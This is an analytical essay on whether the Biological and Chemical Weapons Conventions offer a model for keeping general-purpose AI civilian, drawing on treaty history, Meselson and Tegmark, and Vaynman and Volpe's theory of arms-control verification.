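# The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions as Precedents for Keeping General-Purpose AI Civilian

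## What the two conventions ban and what they permit

Nearly all states have given up disease and poison as weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened in 1993. Each treaty bans a whole class of weapon but leaves the science behind it open. Laboratories still grow dangerous microbes to make vaccines, and factories still produce tonnes of chemicals that armies once used as gas. Biology and chemistry have remained large, commercial and mostly civilian fields, so the two treaties are a natural precedent when asking whether artificial intelligence (AI) could do the same.

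### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

Both conventions grew out of a much shorter agreement, the Geneva Protocol, which governments signed on 17 June 1925. It prohibits the use in war of poisonous gases and of "bacteriological methods of warfare". It took effect on 8 February 1928 and is still in force. The protocol bans only use, so a member could still develop, produce and stockpile gas.

Even the ban on use had large exceptions. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes the agreement as a contract in which members bound themselves only towards one another, and a member attacked with gas could reply in kind. Many governments stated this in formal reservations when they joined. Their commitment was closer to a promise not to use gas first against fellow members than to a renunciation of gas, and it did not protect colonies or rebel groups. Most members have since withdrawn those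 reservations. Zanders counts 146 parties as of April 2025, and adds that most countries and legal scholars now think the ban on use binds every state, member or not.

The negotiators first considered a ban on exporting poison gas, which an American senator, Theodore Burton, proposed on the second day of the Geneva conference on the arms trade. A French delegate, Colonel Réquin, asked which chemicals had no use in war and which served both war and peace. According to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), the conference's technical committee put the problem to chemists, physiologists and bacteriologists, who replied that the materials of chemical warfare were "in everyday use in peace industries". One professor saw very little difference between making medicines and making war gases. Another warned that a chemical factory could switch to war production "almost overnight".

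An export ban would also have been unfair, because countries with a chemical industry would have kept their own supply of gas while countries without one could not have bought any. The committee unanimously rejected the idea and recommended instead that all nations regard chemical warfare as unlawful.

Technology of this kind, with both civilian and military applications, is now called *dual use*. In biology the term also covers work that anyone could misuse, whether a terrorist or an army. Telling a weapon from an industrial product becomes a problem only when somebody tries to control the technology. No official had to do it while states could lawfully make, sell and fire gas. The delegates of 1925 ran into the problem within weeks of trying to control gas, and they avoided it by regulating what armies did on the battlefield and leaving factories alone. The two later conventions had to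 deal with factories as well.

### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

During the 1960s and into 1970, the Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty on biological and chemical weapons. They agreed to deal with biological weapons first in March 1971, after President Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969. The BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

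The BWC's core ban is in Article I. Members agree "never in any circumstances" to develop, make, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep microbes or toxins whose kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease; toxins are poisons that living things make, or synthetic copies of them.) The article also forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It names no microbes, and whether a sample is lawful depends on what its owner has it for and how much of it there is. Diplomats call this rule the *general-purpose criterion*, and the CWC shares it.

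The BWC's ban opens with the words "never in any circumstances," so each member stays bound whatever its enemies do, whereas under the Geneva Protocol one side's breach released the other.

The text of the BWC does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that it only reaffirms the Geneva Protocol. Still, a state that complies with the BWC's ban on making or holding these weapons has none to use, and UNODA accordingly says the treaty "effectively prohibits" use as well.

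A more serious gap is that the BWC has no inspectors or implementing organisation. It has only a support unit in Geneva, which the members agreed in 2022 to enlarge from three staff to four (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, 2025). A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

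The CWC opened for signature in January 1993, two decades after the BWC, and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans the use of chemical weapons outright, as well as their development, production, stockpiling and transfer. It also requires members to destroy the weapons they have. The BWC required this too, but no outside body checked whether its members had done it. Under the CWC, a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sends inspectors to check the destruction and to visit civilian chemical plants. Three lists of chemicals, the Schedules, determine what members must declare and open to inspection, but the ban covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon.

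The OPCW's background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) reports that by July 2023 members had destroyed all 72,304 tons of their declared chemical weapons, with the United States the last to finish. It also reports that fourteen states had declared 97 production facilities, of which they demolished 74 and converted the other 23, nearly a quarter, to peaceful use.

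Judging by the outlines from the BWC Implementation Support Unit and in OPCW's *Article I*, the main articles of the two treaties are similar in much of what they cover but differ on inspections.

| Subject | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Core ban | Article I | Article I |
| Existing weapons | Article II: destroy them or divert them to peaceful purposes | Articles I, IV and V: destroy them under international inspection |
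| Helping others to get weapons | Banned by Article III | Banned by Article I |
| National laws and measures | Article IV | Article VII |
| Checks on civilian industry | None | Article VI |
| Implementing body | None | Article VIII: the OPCW |
| Suspected breaches | Articles V and VI: consultation, then complaint to the Security Council | Article IX: consultation, fact-finding, inspection at another member's request |
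| Aid to a member in danger | Article VII | Article X |
| Peaceful exchange | Article X | Article XI |

Nearly every state belongs to both conventions. UNODA lists 189 parties to the BWC. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed it but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have not signed it. The CWC had 193 parties in August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025). Israel has signed the CWC but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor ratified it. Egypt and Israel are the only states outside both conventions. All five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States, Russia and China, belong to both.

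Joining a convention does not guarantee that a state will comply with it. The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme in breach of it. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, but the OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. It later identified Syrian forces as the perpetrators of some chemical attacks.

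### What stays lawful

The permissions are as broad as the bans. Under the BWC, a state, company or university may work with any microbe or toxin, including the most lethal, if the kind and amount fit a peaceful, preventive or protective purpose. Permitted work includes medicine, vaccines, farming, basic research and biodefence, which means detecting biological attacks and protecting people from them. Biodefence often requires laboratories to handle the same agents an attacker might choose.

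The CWC describes the same sort of protected activity in more detail. Members may use chemicals for industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes, and for protection against chemical weapons. They may also use chemicals for military purposes that don't depend on the chemicals' poisonous effect, such as fuels and explosives.

Neither treaty made its science strictly civilian. Each banned one military use, the deliberate use of disease or poison as a weapon, and left the others alone. Armed forces still employ biologists and chemists and buy the two industries' products. The narrowness of these bans limits how well the treaties serve as a model for "civilian AI".

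The civilian industries that the two conventions permit are very large. The European Union's chemical industry has a turnover of €635 billion and employs 1.2 million people, according to *European Chemical Industry*, a summary by Cefic, the industry's trade association. Europe has 13 per cent of the world market, which implies worldwide sales of nearly €5 trillion a year, and China has about 45 per cent. Biotechnology, the commercial use of living cells and their products, has also grown and spread across borders. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, report that this growth has increased the volume of transfers subject to states' export controls. They also report that the number of high- and medium-containment laboratories, which are built to handle dangerous microbes safely, is rising.

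### The promise of peaceful exchange

Both treaties require their members to support civilian science as well as allow it. Article X of the BWC commits BWC members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses of biology. It also requires them to carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development.

Article XI of the CWC repeats the promise and adds to it. Members have the right to research, produce, acquire, transfer and use chemicals, subject to the rest of the treaty. They may not maintain restrictions on trade with each other that are incompatible with their treaty obligations and would hold back peaceful chemistry. They must also review their existing rules on the chemical trade to make them consistent with the treaty (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article XI Economic and Technological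 Development*).

These clauses are part of what states get in return for accepting the bans. In 1925, countries without a chemical industry feared that controls would make permanent the advantage of those that had one. The exchange articles address the same fear by offering states that give up the weapons a claim to share in the science. In practice the help is fairly modest. Under the BWC it has lately included regional workshops and a fellowship programme for young scientists. The OPCW runs a centre for chemistry and technology where specialists from member states train and carry out laboratory exercises.

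The promise is also in tension with the ban, because equipment and know-how that help a vaccine maker can help a weapons maker. Article III of the BWC forbids members to assist anyone in acquiring biological weapons, and states enforce that duty partly through export controls on dual-use goods. The CWC bars trade in the chemicals on its first two Schedules with states that have not joined. When a government refuses an export licence, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is preventing a weapon or denying a poorer country the development that the treaty promised. The OPCW calls reconciling these aims "a very delicate balancing-act", and neither treaty contains a formula for it.

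### The question for AI

Smith and colleagues define AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. Some AI does a single job, such as spotting faults on a production line. *General-purpose AI* means models that can each do many kinds of task, both civilian and military. A model that summarises a company's sales reports can also summarise reconnaissance reports without being rebuilt. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and it would be the most general-purpose kind of AI.

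That makes AI a dual-use technology, so Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examined the two conventions and three nuclear and export-control arrangements for lessons about AI agreements. They concluded that inspection had been vital to the CWC and that the lack of it had undermined the BWC. They focused on how an international AI agreement should work, such as who inspects, who votes and how the rules keep up with the technology. A prior question is whether anyone can separate civilian AI from military AI.

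Could AI be developed openly, even by a government project, while its use in weapons is ruled out? The question is most pressing when a government is the developer. Wasil and colleagues mention proposals to move some advanced AI development into a joint international project focused on safety. States would be unlikely to fund such a project, or to trust a rival's national version of it, if they expected its results to be used in weapons.

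One view is that states could ban AI weapons according to their purpose, as they did with biological and chemical weapons, and leave research, industry and public laboratories free. Another is that AI is too general for this, because a model that is useful in an office is just as useful in a military headquarters, and no major power would agree to do without it. A third view is that both soldiers and civilians will use AI, but states could still agree to keep it out of a few military uses, such as the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

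## The case that AI could stay civilian as biology and chemistry did

Campaigners against AI weapons have pointed to biology and chemistry for more than a decade. On 28 July 2015, at the opening of an international AI conference, researchers announced an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) states that most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons, just as most chemists and biologists have none in building chemical or biological ones. The researchers also feared that other people's AI weapons would "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, published the text with an early count of 2,981 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 from other people. The researchers who signed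 included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on large-scale risks from technology, bases a broader hope for AI on the same comparison. His model is Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who helped persuade the US government to give up biological weapons. In a conversation with Meselson on the institute's podcast, *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), Tegmark held up biologists as a role model for every other science.

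Put together from the letter, Tegmark's talks and Meselson's writings, the argument for keeping AI civilian runs as follows.

1. Biology and chemistry could both arm states, yet people now know them mainly for cures and materials. Biology, Tegmark says, is "such a strong brand".
2. The two conventions forbade a purpose and left research free. Meselson (2001), in *The Problem of Biological Weapons*, explained that the general-purpose criterion was meant to "avoid hampering legitimate activities".
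3. Scientists helped to draw the line, and their own fields gained from it. Chemists and biologists, according to the 2015 letter, "broadly supported" the treaties.
4. An early ban keeps arsenals from growing, and with them the officials and laboratories that would defend them. The letter's signatories thought the "key question" was whether to start an AI arms race or prevent one.

### Meselson's campaign

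Meselson came to biological weapons by accident, as he recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94. A chemist friend advised the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Meselson spent a summer there in the early 1960s. The agency assigned him to work on nuclear weapons, but he knew nothing about them and asked to study biological weapons instead. At Fort Detrick, the centre of the American programme, his guide showed him a seven-storey building with false windows where the government made anthrax, and said biological weapons would save money because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones.

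Meselson thought the best argument against biological weapons was that they were cheap, because a country that already had nuclear weapons should want mass destruction to stay too expensive for everyone else. He also hated to see governments pervert biology, his own science, and he feared a hidden kind of warfare, against crops or even genes, that would never clearly begin or end.

Meselson lobbied officials, many of whom he knew through Harvard, and supplied science journalists across the country with material. He also wrote papers for Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard neighbour who was by then President Nixon's national security adviser. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, his government still had to decide about toxins. One option was to give up toxins from living things but keep the right to use synthetic versions. Meselson argued against this in a paper that borrowed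 a line from a *Washington Post* editorial, which asked how a president could renounce typhoid only to embrace botulism. Kissinger later told a colleague that this had made up Nixon's mind. The BWC also covers toxins regardless of how they are made.

Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, said Meselson was responsible for the BWC "more than any other person in the world", according to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018). But Meselson told the Future of Life Institute that the idea for the treaty came from the British and that no one person could have brought it about.

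In his essay, presented at a conference of the Pugwash movement of scientists in August 2000, Meselson asked whether armies would intensively exploit biotechnology as they had every major technology before it, including metallurgy, explosives, aviation, electronics and nuclear energy. He thought biotechnology might be different, because states had so rarely used disease and poison in the hundreds of wars since the technology to do so became available. The only use of biological weapons he counted was Japan's in Manchuria. For chemical weapons he listed several exceptions after the First World War, including attacks on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish towns. He wrote that people have generally reviled disease and poison as weapons, though they have often venerated weapons that cut or blast.

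In his account, treaties turn that revulsion into an agreed norm, put cheats at risk of exposure, and isolate states that don't join. He expected the outcome to depend mostly on what the major powers did, and much less on terrorists or minor states.

Meselson's essay on biology is hard to extend to AI. He listed technologies that armies had already exploited and presented biotechnology as a possible first exception. The list includes electronics, which AI runs on. AI also arouses nothing like the old horror of poison, so an advocate of civilian AI would have to create a stigma, whereas Meselson could appeal to an existing one.

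### What the ban did for biology

As evidence that the ban worked, Tegmark points mostly to biology's reputation and record. He says that MIT students asked about biology would mention new medicines, never bioweapons. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) quotes his claim that the ban created a stigma so strong that, "despite treaty cheating", there are almost no bioterror attacks and almost all biotechnology funding is civilian. In his 2018 talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark gave biologists and chemists the credit because they had pushed hard for the bans.

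This is some evidence that the treaty was the cause, but it isn't proof. Vaccines and antibiotics had given biology a good reputation long before 1972, and Nixon renounced biological weapons before the BWC existed, for reasons that may have had little to do with stigma. Things might have turned out much the same without the treaty.

The claim that scientists don't want to build such weapons has a similar problem, because their reluctance matters most in a country whose government has already decided against the weapons. Tegmark said that he would have a hard time recruiting even one biology student for a secret weapons project at MIT today, and he is probably right. But by Meselson's own figures, Fort Detrick employed about 3,400 people at the end of the Second World War, many of them on weapons, and the Soviet Union found enough scientists to expand its programme after the BWC opened for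 signature.

The claim that biology gained from the ban, or at least lost nothing, has better support. Part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research institute. Meselson also rejected the idea that war stimulates basic science. He said that military demand had sped up radar, but had also put Francis Crick, who later co-discovered the structure of DNA, to work on magnetic torpedoes. AI researchers might have more to lose than biologists did, since armed forces have long funded computing research. But a ban on one kind of weapon need not end that funding.

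Tegmark also relies on stigma to answer the objection that states will cheat. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *AI and Physics*, he recalled Meselson telling him that a 1 per cent chance of catching a cheat is usually enough. A large state that already has nuclear weapons would gain little from a secret arsenal, he reasoned, and exposure would embarrass it and free its rivals to rearm. Meselson himself was more demanding when he told the Future of Life Institute that a treaty needs "a pretty impressive ability" to find one forbidden item among many, and a heavy penalty for getting caught. The BWC has provided neither the ability nor the penalty.

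### Whether "AI weapon" has a clear meaning

To copy the conventions, states would have to define what they were banning. In an online forum post on the BWC's lessons for AI, one writer remarked in passing that a complete ban on "AI weapons", whatever that meant, was unlikely. A commenter disagreed and suggested that governments could ban research on lethal autonomous weapons, and even research devoted to creating AGI, without banning image classification or text generation. The writer replied that an AI weapon was very hard to define. The commenter gave the example of a system designed to identify and destroy targets on its own, and thought that separating it from related civilian technology would not be much harder than separating biological weapons from civilian biology.

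The commenter's example shows that states could define some AI weapons, but the original argument was about a complete ban, and one clear example does not define a whole class. Biological weapons all work by disease or poison, so a single rule about purpose can cover them. Militaries might use AI to choose targets, translate intercepted messages or plan fuel deliveries, and it is hard to say which of those uses makes it a weapon.

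The suggestion about AGI research has a different weakness as an analogy. A ban on creating AGI would stop civilian developers as well as armies, so it would remove the freedom of research that makes the BWC an attractive model.

Campaigners have mostly avoided the problem by asking for a narrower ban. The one that the signatories proposed in 2015 covers only "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It would exclude cruise missiles, and drones for which people make every targeting decision. Noel Sharkey, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Cussins that the campaign wanted a human to control the selection of targets and the use of violent force in every attack, and did not want to ban autonomous systems "in the civilian or military world". Under this approach, an army could still use AI for almost anything else.

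Meselson doubts that even this narrower line will hold. He first told Tegmark that he hadn't thought about autonomous weapons enough to have an opinion. Later in the conversation, he said that biological and chemical weapons break with older ways of fighting, but that a continuous path leads from fists and stones through bullets and drones to autonomous weapons, and he was "not so sure that you could stop it". Tegmark conceded that drawing the line would be harder than it was for biology.

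An older worry of Meselson's supports the same conclusion. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (1966) reported his fear that non-lethal chemical and biological weapons would be an "opening wedge" for lethal ones, because armies would make, distribute and use both in about the same way. Similarly, an army whose software recommends targets for human approval already has most of what it needs to attack without that approval.

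### Cheap weapons and early bans

The case for acting early rests on the low price of autonomous weapons. Meselson had been struck at Fort Detrick by how cheap biological weapons would be, and this was his main reason for opposing them. The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons warned that because they need no costly or rare materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and warlords through the black market. Tegmark told Meselson that people now recommend autonomous weapons because they will be so cheap, and Meselson agreed that even one such weapon could do great harm in a terrorist's hands.

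This appeal to self-interest gives powerful states a reason to accept a ban even if they feel no moral revulsion. It works well for small armed drones but less well for the most capable general-purpose AI, because a state that leads in an expensive technology has less reason to fear that everyone else will soon have it.

Both conventions came fairly late. The United States had been developing biological weapons for nearly thirty years when Nixon renounced them, and the CWC arrived when its future members held tens of thousands of tons of chemical agents. Biological weapons had a weak constituency because the American armed services disliked them, not because the ban came early. According to Meselson, the Air Force could not calculate how many aircraft an attack would need, the Army worried about infecting its own soldiers, and the Navy wanted clean ships. The weapons' developers had friends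 in Congress who kept them funded, but officers who dealt with chemical and biological weapons seldom rose above colonel.

Autonomous weapons have more influential supporters than biological weapons did. Meselson said that the US military and DARPA, its advanced research agency, were "very interested" in them. That interest strengthens the argument for acting quickly, but it also means that a ban on AI weapons would have to overcome opposition that the BWC never faced.

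### Some AI weapons, or all of AGI

The comparison with biology and chemistry supports a modest claim, that states can ban some AI weapons, and a stronger one, that they can keep AGI as a whole out of military use.

Nearly all the campaigning has been for the modest claim. When AI researchers and companies pledged in July 2018 not to help build lethal autonomous weapons, Common Dreams (2018) quoted the view that such weapons are "as disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons" and that states should deal with them in the same way. The signatories were more careful in the pledge itself, writing that lethal autonomous weapons had characteristics "quite different from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons" (reproduced in Slashdot, *Killer Robots Would Be 'Dangerously Destabilizing' Force in the World*, 2018). They feared that a single group could set off an arms race the world had no means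 of managing.

Recent appeals cover a wider subject but take a similar form. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 300 prominent figures have backed since September 2025, asks governments to agree on limits to the most dangerous AI. Its organisers cite the BWC as proof that hostile powers could cooperate even during the Cold War. When a reader objected online that the Soviet Union had cheated, an organiser replied that this was why the call mentioned verification and enforcement. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), from a group that helped launch the call, lists lethal autonomous weapons among several categories of unacceptable risk. Neither appeal asks armed forces to give up AI.

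*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty against AI far more capable than people, also lists the conventions among the precedents for a proposal that goes much further. The speaker claims only that states have done such things before "to some extent", which doesn't make the proposed treaty normal or safe. Like a ban on AGI research, the treaty would apply to civilian laboratories too.

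Tegmark comes closest to the strong claim. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wanted people to think of AI as they think of biology, as a source of solutions. But the agreements he discussed there were about weapons. One would require autonomous weapons to be above a certain size and cost, to keep them from spreading to everyone. An army could comply with that and still use AGI to plan its campaigns.

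The strong claim would also restrict AI more than the conventions restricted biology or chemistry, each of which lost only one military use. Its advocates would have to show that a rule about purpose can work for a system that serves nearly every purpose, and the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give reasons to doubt that. The modest claim requires only a workable definition of a few weapons. Both claims depend on Tegmark being right that stigma kept states away from biological and chemical weapons, rather than their poor military value, and that stigma can restrain states again when a major power cheats.

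## The case that AI is too general to be kept apart from military use

Few people in this debate deny that the same AI can serve an office and an army, but that alone doesn't show that states can't keep it out of weapons. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, and states have still managed to limit warships, rockets and poison gas. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tries to explain why states succeed in limiting some technologies and fail with others. Two years later, Vaynman and Volpe applied their explanation to AI and made the most developed argument that it cannot follow the precedent of biology and chemistry.

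### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

Each side in an arms control agreement wants to monitor the other closely enough to catch cheating, but what it learns could also help it plan an attack or copy a product. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring would reveal violations without exposing important secrets. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology strongly influence whether such a level exists.

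*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Foreign intelligence services could recognise a battleship in a shipyard by its guns and armour, without going aboard. A laboratory that grows microbes can look much the same whether it is making a vaccine or a weapon, so outsiders would have to go in and look closely. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes:

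- physical properties, such as size, shape and materials
- the development process, meaning how far the military and civilian versions share equipment and production methods
- doctrine and deployment, meaning whether armed forces station and operate the technology in ways that civilians don't
- conversion speed, meaning how quickly a state could turn the civilian version into a military one

*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many secrets monitoring exposes. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little beyond the country's nuclear work, but inspectors at a drone factory might learn trade secrets and details of power systems and production lines that matter to many other weapons. Integration has two attributes, pervasiveness (the range of the technology's uses) and marginal cost (the price of making and fielding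 one more unit). Marginal cost matters because cheap technologies spread further, especially if they began as commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because they assume governments worry first about their forces and then about their industries.

Rating each technology high or low on the two features gives four zones. Agreements should be easiest to reach when a technology is easy to distinguish and has few uses. If it is hard to distinguish but has few uses, states need intrusive inspections and can accept them. If it is easy to distinguish but widely used, inspections are risky but mostly unnecessary, since spies and satellites can monitor compliance. If it is both hard to distinguish and widely used, an agreement would need close inspection that no state could safely allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this last zone the *dead zone* and expect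 arms control to fail there.

### How 24 technologies fell across the zones

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapons platform in the modern era, and counted 24. Some changed character over time, so they divided the list into 29 episodes. For each one, they looked at whether states had tried to agree on limits and what monitoring those states had accepted.

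| Type of technology | Expected prospects | Episodes | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, niche | Best | 2: long-range rockets from 1970, space technology before 1970 | Limits on both |
| Hard to distinguish, niche | Modest, with intrusive inspection or a narrow ban | 6: chemical technology, nuclear technology, biotechnology before 1953, early firearms, rockets before 1970, hypersonic vehicles | Limits on the first three, none on the rest |
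| Easy to distinguish, widely used | Modest, with little or restricted inspection | 16, mostly conventional arms such as warships, aircraft and artillery | Limits in many cases, eight of them without any cooperative monitoring |
| Hard to distinguish, widely used | Dead zone | 5: cyber weapons, drones from 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953, space technology from 1970 | Only the BWC |

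Long-range rockets are some of the best evidence for the theory because they moved from one zone to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Other scholars attribute this change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point instead to a 1971 American intelligence estimate, whose analysts could by then tell missiles from space rockets by their design and launch facilities.

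Space weapons became harder to ban as satellites became more general. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American analysts were confident they could recognise an orbiting weapon, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. During the 1970s satellites took on many more military and commercial jobs, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it couldn't verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections would risk disclosing too much.

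These two histories are more persuasive than the tally in the table because they show the same rivals getting different results as a technology changed. But Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology matters when other things are equal, and other things were seldom equal during the Cold War. The 1964 talks came before the superpowers had reached nuclear parity, and the first anti-satellite talks lapsed in 1979, the year détente ended. The tally also has only five episodes in the dead zone, the part that matters most for AI, and Vaynman and Volpe scored the cases for their own theory.

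### Chemistry and biology have the same scores

In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate civilian and military chemical technology as hard to tell apart. Sarin, a nerve agent, and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids. Many chemical plants can make civilian or military products and switch quickly between them. The civilian economy uses chemicals almost everywhere, but armies confined chemical weapons to specialist units with a narrow range of tasks. Vaynman and Volpe therefore count the technology as niche on the military side. That places it among the technologies for which states can accept intrusive inspections, and the CWC, which provides for them, fits that pattern well.

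Vaynman and Volpe classify biotechnology separately for 1915 to 1953 and for the years after. In the first period, its military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, but it had few uses of any kind. The Geneva Protocol fits their theory because it banned only battlefield use, which everyone can see. After 1953, they score biotechnology as hard to distinguish, niche in the armed forces and widespread in the civilian economy. They gave chemistry the same scores, yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone.

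Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to the two industries. Chemical companies already worked under domestic regulators and had few secrets left to protect because their technology was mature, so governments could persuade them to accept inspection. Biotechnology companies opposed it because they were guarding new discoveries. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the scores alone were not enough to determine where either technology belonged. Vaynman and Volpe had to study the negotiations to learn whether military or commercial worries had prevailed, but the zones are supposed to predict how negotiations turn out.

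The 1953 boundary is also doubtful. Scientists discovered the structure of DNA that year, but by Vaynman and Volpe's own account, the uses of biotechnology multiplied only after 1973, when a practical method of genetic engineering arrived. Governments negotiated the BWC between 1968 and 1971, when biotechnology was arguably still a niche technology. The theory expects inspections of such technologies to be tolerable, but the Soviet Union refused them.

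Vaynman and Volpe treat the BWC as a flawed exception. They rate its support for their theory as only "moderate", because they expected almost no agreements in the dead zone, yet states signed this one. They think what followed partly supports the theory, since other states struggled to detect Soviet cheating and later talks on verification failed. They also suggest that having no treaty might have been better than having this one.

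The BWC nonetheless shows that states can sign a treaty in the dead zone, even if they can't check compliance. The United States took that risk partly because it saw little military use in biological weapons and assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat, but few governments think that way about AI.

### From the dataset to AI

Vaynman and Volpe made their full case about AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They argue that civilian and military AI are virtually identical from the outside, so checking compliance with an agreement would require extensive access to internal systems and code. Because AI is also deeply integrated into armed forces and industry, this access could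 reveal algorithms, training data and patterns of deployment that a rival could exploit. They conclude that the harm transparency does to security will always outweigh the benefit of restraint, whatever the state of relations between the governments.

They therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. States accept those inspections because they reveal little about the rest of a country's military power. In their view, inspecting a general-purpose model would reveal more, because the model can't be separated from a country's other military capabilities in the same way.

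Vaynman and Volpe argue in their chapter that AI also makes the military and civilian uses of other technologies harder to tell apart, because it speeds up conversion from one to the other and removes visible differences between them. Armies turned commercial drones into weapons during the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to shorten such conversions from months to hours, because engineers can retrain software faster than they can rebuild machines. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so it could pass for a cargo ship with automatic navigation. In biology, where military and civilian work were already hard to tell apart, a laboratory that misused a drug-discovery model might show no outward sign of it.

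This is a good description of why AI is hard to inspect, but it isn't backed by the 2023 dataset, which didn't include AI. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left out technologies that are not themselves weapons or weapon platforms, including components, means of production, support systems, and "enablers" such as electricity. In 2025 they described AI as an enabling technology and compared it to electricity, so their own rules would have excluded it.

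Vaynman and Volpe did quickly score some of the excluded technologies for illustration. They rated semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used, which would put them in the dead zone. No treaty limits these technologies, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. But they warned that this would "likely overstate the effect of technology", since states gain little from jointly giving up electricity and never seriously tried. Likewise, if there is no AI treaty in ten years, the dead zone may be the cause, or governments may simply have wanted the technology.

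How the technology is defined matters even more than whether AI belongs on the list. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that armies use chemicals in explosives, fuels, foams and resins, but they rate chemistry as niche only because they consider chemical weapons alone. For AI, they consider every use at once. If they had treated chemistry the same way, it would also have fallen in the dead zone, and the CWC would look impossible.

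They could fairly answer that a chemical weapon contains a particular substance that an inspector can sample, whereas many military uses of AI may run on one general-purpose model. Inspecting one use could then expose the model behind all the others. The exposure would depend on the method, and some researchers hope inspectors can learn enough by monitoring computing power instead of reading code.

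The dataset's closest entry to AI is the one for cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe excluded information technology as a whole, because it is not a weapon, and scored only the tools for breaking into computers or disrupting them. Those tools still fell in the dead zone. A bank's security staff look for holes in their own network with the same programs an attacker might use to break in. American and Russian military delegations discussed a ban in 1996, but no agreement followed. An AI weapon that is purely software probably belongs in the dead zone too. A physical one, such as an armed ship, may be easier to recognise, although drones also fell in the dead zone once they became cheap and common.

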